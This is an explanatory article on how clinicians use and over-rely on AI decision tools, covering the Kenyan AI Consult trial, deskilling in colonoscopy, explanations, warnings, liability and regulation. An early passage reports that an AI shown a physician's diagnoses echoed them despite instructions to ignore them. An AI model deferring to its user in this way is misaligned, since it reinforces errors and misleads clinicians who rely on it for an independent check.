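As a tool becomes more accurate, it is easier for a clinician using it to outperform an unassisted clinician, but harder to outperform the tool alone. CORA's users accepted about 64% of correct advice. At that rate, a clinician using a tool that was 80% accurate would do better than either the clinician or the tool alone, but with a tool that was 90% accurate would do worse than the tool alone. Improving the tool can therefore leave the assisted clinician behind it, even though patients get more right answers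 than before.

In practice, one of the two opinions can influence the other, although the table treats them as separate. Everett and colleagues checked for this in a sample of 58 cases. When the AI saw the physician's answers first, its supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The physician's answers apparently influenced the AI despite instructions to ignore them. An AI that repeats a physician's mistake cannot correct it, and its agreement may make the physician more confident.

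The order of work may matter for this reason, though the evidence is mixed. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that in the 52-study analysis, clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one passed the work to the other. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in total scores between the two orders they tested, but physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored about nine percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

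Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies to find out why some clinicians benefit more than others. Experienced clinicians may gain less, though the studies disagree. That would make sense even if they treated advice just as inexperienced clinicians do, because they make fewer mistakes for a tool to correct. Tools that give reasons for their suggestions can increase trust, even in wrong suggestions, as the citations may have done for CORA's users. Jackson and colleagues recommend that researchers study whether clinicians trust advice when it deserves trust, instead of trying to raise trust in general.

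### The trial in Kenyan clinics

Better answers on written cases help patients only if they lead to better care. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term task performance instead of patient outcomes. A large trial in Kenya measured both.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a tool called AI Consult in 16 clinics that Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often works without a doctor to consult. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

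AI Consult used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check officers' notes automatically as they typed. It showed a green signal if it found no problem, yellow for a minor problem and red for a serious one. Officers could read its suggestions, copy parts into their notes or ignore them.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that, in an earlier Penda study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In the randomised trial, family physicians rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan.

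The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered harm, for example from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Staff who did not know which officers had the tool phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had AI Consult and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not.

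Statistical adjustment reverses the direction of the result, giving the AI group 23% lower odds of failure. This can happen because the researchers randomised officers, not patients, and the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are more likely to come back, the raw totals partly reflect differences between clinics. The adjusted analysis allows for such differences and estimates five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a margin of error from 13 fewer to one more. The tool may have helped slightly, but the trial does not establish that it did.

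The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, a large effect to expect of any tool. They later received an estimate that detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Independent reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

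### Why better diagnoses may not help patients

The notes may have improved more than the diagnoses did. The physicians on the panel judged what officers had written, and officers could copy the AI's wording. A fuller, better-phrased note can earn a higher rating even if the officer would have treated the patient the same way without the AI.

Patients' treatment seems to have changed little. Among feverish patients in the subgroup the researchers checked, 76% got antibiotics with AI Consult and 79% without it. Officers in both groups were about equally likely to diagnose high blood pressure or start treatment for it. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents the model cost to run.

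Officers also ignored much good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the officers' decision about whether to follow it was justified in only 28% of cases. Wu and colleagues found that American physicians also left out appropriate recommendations from a much newer model.

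Most primary care patients whose diagnosis and treatment improve because of a tool would have recovered anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers misdiagnose 100 of every 1,000 patients and a tool corrects 20 of those diagnoses. If treatment would otherwise have failed for two of those 20 patients, the tool prevents two failures per 1,000. In a group the size of Penda's, that would cut failures from about 94 to 85. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of nine between two such groups.

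Some of the benefit may also appear too late for follow-up to detect. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a Penda clinical officer called Njeri, who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and credits AI Consult with prompting her to refer the child. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would otherwise have sent the child home, where he might have seemed well for more than two weeks. A phone call on day 14 might not have revealed that serious missed diagnosis.

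The trial may understate how useful the tool would be elsewhere. Penda already audits its officers' work and gives them feedback, so they may have had less room to improve than officers in other clinics. The trial also used GPT-4o, and OpenAI's newer models are much stronger. But a stronger model would not by itself make officers follow good advice or patients take their medicine.

In the Saudi sepsis trial, by contrast, a crude tool appeared to reduce deaths. Its patients were in hospital and much more likely to die, so faster treatment had more chance to make a difference. A tool's effect on patients therefore depends on where clinicians use it as well as on how good its advice is.

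### Detection rates after AI arrived in Poland

All of these studies measured clinicians while they had the tool or before they had used it for long. A clinician who relies on a tool for months may become worse at working without it, which researchers call deskilling. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, cites a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

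The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas. These growths sometimes turn into cancer, and the doctor can remove them during the procedure. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI tools draw a box around suspicious areas on the screen as the camera moves.

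Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether doctors used it, according to the American College of Gastroenterology (2025). The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

| Period and method | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
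|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived, without AI | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The six-point fall in unaided detection is unlikely to be due to chance, since its confidence interval, about 1.6 to 10.5 points, excludes zero. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

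But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI, and other things changed at the same time. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and Rosenbluth points out in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that busier doctors may have paid less attention to each one. The mix of patients may also have changed, and older patients, for example, have more adenomas.

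Detection with AI, in the third row of the table, was 25.3%, below the original 28.4%. If doctors had only lost the habit of looking carefully, one would expect the tool to make up for it. Something else, such as the workload or the patients, may therefore have lowered detection on all days, or doctors may have begun to search less carefully even with the tool on. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, acknowledged that they could not tell whether doctors saw less without AI or carried out the examination differently, according to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*. The researchers also did not test whether the decline was reversible.

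It is also uncertain how much the decline would harm patients. Most adenomas never become cancer, and the more dangerous advanced ones turned up at nearly the same rate, 0.062 per colonoscopy before AI and 0.063 after. That is reassuring, but the rates are based on only about 50 advanced adenomas before and 40 after, too few to rule out a moderate decline.

If the decline is real and AI caused it, earlier trials of these tools may overstate how much AI improves on ordinary colonoscopy. Yuichi Mori, the senior author, suggests in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* that doctors in those trials may have performed worse than usual without AI because they were also using it on other patients.

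### The Norwegian study and what would settle the question

A 2026 Norwegian study of 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies found no such decline. The doctors' performance without AI did not change significantly, according to the Hungarian news site Life.hu.

The study included enough procedures to make its finding of "no significant change" informative. If about half the unaided colonoscopies took place before AI was introduced and half afterwards, the difference in detection rates would vary by chance by only about 2.5 points either way, so a six-point fall would probably have been visible. But procedures by the same doctor tend to have similar results, which makes the true margin wider, and 13 doctors are a small sample of the profession. Two or three who became more careful could hide a decline among the others. A smaller loss of skill is also possible.

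The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Doctors at the Polish centres may have relied on the tool more, or had less time for each patient. Alternatively, AI may have had no effect on skill in either country, and the Polish decline may have come entirely from the extra work. Neither study is a good basis for predicting what will happen to doctors who use AI every day for years.

A decisive study would randomly assign doctors, not examination dates, to work with or without AI for at least a year, with similar numbers of patients in both groups. Researchers would test all the doctors without AI at the start and at regular intervals. Besides counting adenomas found in real patients, they could use recorded colonoscopies with known growths, so that changes in the patient mix would not affect the results. Recordings would test only whether doctors notice growths visible on the screen. To find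 out whether doctors move the camera less carefully, researchers would also need to review videos of the doctors' own procedures. At the end, the AI group would work without the tool for some months to see whether any lost skill returned.

Such a study would need many doctors. Suppose that each performs 100 unaided colonoscopies during the test period, and that doctors' true detection rates typically differ from the average by about six points. The study would then need roughly 25 doctors in each group to show a fall in the detection rate from 28% to 22%, and about 100 in each group to show a fall from 28% to 25%. Showing an effect on cancer would require far more patients and years of follow-up.

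Robert Wachter doubts that every loss of skill matters. He told Rosenbluth that many doctors would struggle to examine a heart and lungs without a stethoscope, and few people consider that a problem. Omer Ahmad, a London gastroenterologist who published an editorial alongside the Polish study, thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because its performance can change as the world around it changes. He therefore thinks people need to keep supervising it.

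Lost skill does more harm when the tool isn't working. The clinician from the earlier table is right 80% of the time on her own, accepts 64% of correct advice and resists 65% of wrong advice. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, she gives about 887 right answers per 1,000 patients. If her own accuracy fell to 70% and her response to advice stayed the same, she would give about 848 with the tool, a drop of 39. Without the tool, she would drop from 800 to 700. A hospital that measured its doctors only while the AI was switched on would therefore detect less than half of the decline in their unaided accuracy.

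## Whether clinicians can be helped to catch a tool's errors

A doctor who has lost some of her skill is less likely to notice when a tool is wrong. Hospitals and regulators still rely on her to check its advice, and researchers have tested several ways to help her do this. A tool can explain its answers or warn her about doubtful ones. She might also learn from what happens to her patients, or check more carefully if a court could hold her responsible for a mistake.

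A safeguard has to help clinicians reject bad advice without making them reject too much good advice. In the earlier example of a 90% accurate tool and an 80% accurate clinician, the tool alone is right for 180 patients in 1,000 and the clinician alone for 80. If a warning led her to reject 85% of the wrong advice in those 80 cases instead of 65%, it would save 16 correct diagnoses. But if it also lowered her acceptance of correct advice by nine percentage points, she would miss about 16 corrections, and patients would be no better off.

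### Showing clinicians what a biased model looked at

Regulators have asked for explanations more often than any other safeguard. Medical Xpress (2023) describes US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance that called for the logic of AI models to be transparent or explainable, so that clinicians could review it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested the idea in a study published in *JAMA* that year. Clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states read about patients with sudden breathing failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary AI model, and others with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Some clinicians also saw an explanation, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

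Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. An ordinary model with explanations raised their accuracy to about 77%. A biased model lowered it to 61.7%. Adding explanations to the biased model raised accuracy to only 63.9%, and that difference could be due to chance.

The biased model's explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. These should have alerted clinicians to the bias, but two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that an AI model could be biased against particular groups of patients, so many would have had no reason to look for it. A highlighted patch also shows only where the model found its evidence, so the clinician still has to work out how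 the model interpreted it.

### Explanations for lay people and for doctors

Language models can explain a prediction in sentences, which are easier to follow than a highlighted X-ray. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. They asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs, two of which the AI got wrong. They also asked 153 primary care physicians to name the disease in 12 photographs of various skin conditions, of which the AI got about two or three wrong. Each participant saw the AI's prediction either alone or with a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from a language model.

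Written explanations made lay people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 when it was wrong, compared with a rise of 8.6 and a fall of 14.6 when they saw only its prediction. Written explanations still produced the largest overall gain, because the AI was right ten times out of twelve. By these figures, explanations would do better than the prediction alone if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time, though this assumes that a missed melanoma is no worse than a false alarm.

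The physicians gained most from the bare prediction and least from the written explanation, although this difference could be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's interpretation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the explanation against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion.

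The physicians may have caught the AI's mistakes, but the result does not establish that they did. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, and a physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis would show no loss of accuracy. A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that expertise helps, because the students did the same task and relied on the AI more.

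Xu and colleagues also found that the most deferential people had been the least accurate without AI. This result follows partly from their definition of deference, which counted participants as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. A lay person who ignored the AI and judged 70% of photographs correctly would still have a 9% chance of misjudging both of the photographs that the AI got wrong. For someone who judged 50% correctly, the chance would be 25%. Weaker participants would therefore count as deferential more often even if nobody deferred.

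### Radiologists who read the AI's reasoning

Another experiment gave radiologists more detailed explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a medical journal's picture quiz. Some worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

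| Form of advice | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis with a faulty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was too large to attribute to chance. The radiologists followed wrong advice just as often when they could read the reasoning as when they saw only a diagnosis, although Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. With the reasoning, the radiologists accepted somewhat more of the correct advice, and GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. The gain disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where all three forms of advice were right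 or all three were wrong, but it remained in another analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was right.

The list of five protected radiologists from errors much less well. People may assume that a list of five covers every likely possibility and stop thinking of others. But the AI made its mistakes on different cases in each format, so some of the gap between 80% and 30% may come from differences between the cases.

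In the 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 23 of the 34 studies that measured clinicians' decisions found that AI explanations improved them. Only six studies measured safety, and of these, two found a benefit, two found harm, and two found mixed effects or none. Explanations can improve the average decision by making correct advice more convincing, while doing little to help clinicians catch wrong advice.

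### A traffic light for doubtful advice

A warning can show a clinician which advice to doubt, while an explanation leaves her to judge whether the advice is sound. Skitka found that adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference, perhaps because a constant warning does not help anyone decide what to check. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tried warnings that varied from case to case.

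The trial involved 72 physicians who had trained in using AI, like those in Qazi's first trial. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers averaged ratings from three language models from different families to get the rating for each case.

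Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. This is the most encouraging result for any of these safeguards. But the figure combines cases where the advice was wrong with cases where it was correct, and the effect in a hospital depends on how much the warnings change scores in each kind of case. If the warnings made no difference when the advice was correct, they raised scores by about 15 points when it was wrong.

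Suppose instead that the warnings raised scores by 20 points when the advice was wrong and lowered them by 5 when it was correct, because some physicians rejected good recommendations. With errors in half the cases, the average gain would be 7.5 points, almost exactly what the trial found. In a clinic where one recommendation in ten is wrong, the same warnings would lower the average score by 2.5 points. Hospitals would therefore need to know how often such a system warns against correct advice before installing it.

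Planted errors may also be easier for other models to detect than real ones. The researchers put the mistakes into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the three rating models were not especially likely to make them too. When a language model makes a mistake of its own on a hard case, other models may make the same one and give the wrong answer a green light. A physician who has learned to trust the light might then check less carefully than she would have without it.

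The warnings also gave physicians information from three more models, so they could have helped as a second source of advice without making anyone more critical. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

### Why experience can hide a tool's errors

Clinicians might not need warnings if they could learn a tool's weaknesses from their own patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with 223 physicians across two experiments. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half not very sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

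The AI's labels did not predict how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The 105 physicians still treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct answer for both was 50. They rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, a little above neutral.

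The physicians' decisions helped to hide the error. If a doctor follows the labels exactly, treating all 30 "sensitive" patients and none of the others, about 21 of the treated patients will recover, compared with 6 of the untreated. She would see the same difference if she had picked the 30 patients at random, but it can seem to prove the AI right. To discover the error, she has to treat some patients from each group and compare only those who received the drug.

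Most of the physicians treated some patients from each group, so they had the evidence they needed, but the overall recovery totals were still misleading. At the average treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others. A physician who compared these totals would conclude that the AI was broadly right, unless she remembered that she had treated fewer patients in the second group.

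In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The other 118 physicians treated 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the rest. They rated the useless drug 68 out of 100 for the first group and 47 for the second. The rating of 68 was almost as high as the one physicians had given the working drug. With so many treated patients recovering, few seem to have noticed that untreated patients recovered just as often.

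The experiments do not show that AI caused this pattern, because Vinas and colleagues had found it in an earlier study of lay people who were not told that the labels came from an AI. The physicians also had no other information about the patients or the disease, so following the labels at the start was reasonable. Their later judgements about the drug are harder to defend, because they could have based them on the recoveries they saw. In the first experiment, physicians who doubted the AI's reliability did not follow its labels noticeably less. Asking clinicians whether they trust a tool may therefore reveal little about how much they use it.

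Errors in real tools can go unnoticed in the same way. If radiologists order biopsies mainly for the areas that software marks, most of the cancers they find will be in marked areas, even if the software misses many others. Another hospital may find a missed cancer years later, and the radiologist may never hear about it.

### Blame for disagreeing with the AI

The threat of a lawsuit might make clinicians more careful, but it might also make them agree with the tool more often. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment in which 282 people acted as jurors in an invented case. A patient arrives at an emergency department with neurological symptoms, and an AI correctly flags the brain scan as abnormal. The radiologist sees no bleeding, and the patient is given a blood thinner and suffers permanent brain damage.

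About half of the jurors read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and 106 of these 142 jurors (75%) found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. The others read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan alone and then again with the AI's result, and 74 of these 140 (53%) found a failure. The radiologist's mistake and the harm to the patient were the same in both versions.

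Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* summarises the researchers' earlier work with the same case, which found that jurors were harder on a radiologist who disagreed with the AI than on one who agreed with it. A radiologist who misses a bleed is therefore legally safer if the AI missed it too. One of the researchers, Grayson Baird, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with the AI, because if they disagree and are wrong, it "will be used against you".

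Suppose an AI flags 1,000 scans that a radiologist considers normal, and she is right about 999 of them. If she overrules the AI every time, one patient may suffer serious harm, and that patient's lawyer can show the jury the flag. If she orders another test for everyone, 999 people go through unnecessary worry and expense, but few of them will sue. Agreeing with the AI makes her less likely to be sued, even though her judgement is nearly always right.

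This pressure may also exist where juries do not decide such cases. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked people in the US and Germany about a doctor whose cancer patient came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision. The 1,202 US adults gave these average ratings:

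| Dose the doctor chose | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For either dose, agreement with the AI raised the rating by about 0.4 points. The study also included 248 German physicians, because courts there usually appoint medical experts to judge such cases. They too thought it more reasonable to accept the AI's advice to give the standard dose than to reject it. Tacconelli and colleagues find the results reassuring because they suggest that fear of lawsuits need not stop doctors from using AI. But they are less reassuring if a hospital relies on those doctors to reject bad advice.

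Neither study shows that real doctors defer to AI because they fear being sued. A small 2023 pilot, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, comes closer. Radiologists read four abnormal chest X-rays that a supposed AI had wrongly called normal. They missed the abnormality in 2.7% of readings without the AI, in 33.0% when they believed its results would be kept on record, and in 26.7% when they believed the results would be deleted. Most of the increase in misses therefore occurred even when radiologists expected the results to be deleted. The record may have added a little pressure, but chance could explain the difference between 26.7% and 33.0%.

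Courts and hospitals could reduce the pressure on radiologists. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that mock jurors were more lenient when they learned how often the AI made mistakes. Radiologists can also preserve an independent opinion by reading each scan before they see the AI's result and again afterward. But Michael Bernstein, who led the mock-jury study, told AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that reading twice takes longer, and a hospital may have bought the AI to save time. The study shows that jurors forgive a missed bleed more easily after two readings, but not that a second reading finds more bleeds. According to AJMC (2026), nobody has tested whether reading twice protects a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

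### What American and European rules assume

To qualify for the 2016 US exemption from device regulation, software must let clinicians review the basis for its advice. It must also work with medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines, and give its recommendations to a health professional. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.

The FDA's guidance on the law, which the agency revised in January 2026, explains how developers can make such a review possible. They should describe the patients and users the software is for, the data it needs, how its algorithm works and how well it performed in testing. The software should also flag when important information about a patient is missing. The FDA does not expect clinicians to have time for this review in an emergency, so software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alert, does not qualify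 for the exemption.

The experiments give this approach only limited support. Jabbour's model read X-rays, so the exemption would not cover it. But most students in the prescribing experiment did not look up the kind of information the law refers to, and CORA's citations seemed to make some wrong answers more convincing. Clinicians also cannot tell from a description of the software's average performance whether it is wrong about a particular patient.

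The FDA has also relaxed its guidance on software that gives a single answer. The 2022 version generally excluded software that gave one specific recommendation, partly because the FDA thought people were more likely to over-rely on a single answer than on a list. Under the 2026 version, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues followed wrong advice far more often when it came in a list, so the earlier assumption may have been mistaken, at least for lists that rank the possibilities.

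The EU's AI Act explicitly addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can "remain aware" of this tendency, understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Manufacturers of these devices did not yet have to comply in December 2026. The Act originally applied these duties to them from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028 at the latest.

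Awareness is probably a weak safeguard, since training only partially protected Skitka's students, and the trained physicians in Qazi's first trial still did worse when given wrong advice. Being able to override a tool also does little good if the clinician sees no reason to do so. Article 14 does not require that people catch a minimum share of errors, so a developer could provide clear instructions and an override button without knowing whether clinicians would notice a mistake.

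Before a tool is sold, regulators could ask its developer to plant errors in realistic cases and record how clinicians respond to both wrong and correct advice. Hospitals could then check a random sample of the patients the tool did not flag, which would reveal errors that clinicians miss in ordinary practice. This would take a lot of work for rare conditions. If a tool misses a disease in one of every 1,000 patients it does not flag, a hospital would have to re-examine about 3,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed case.
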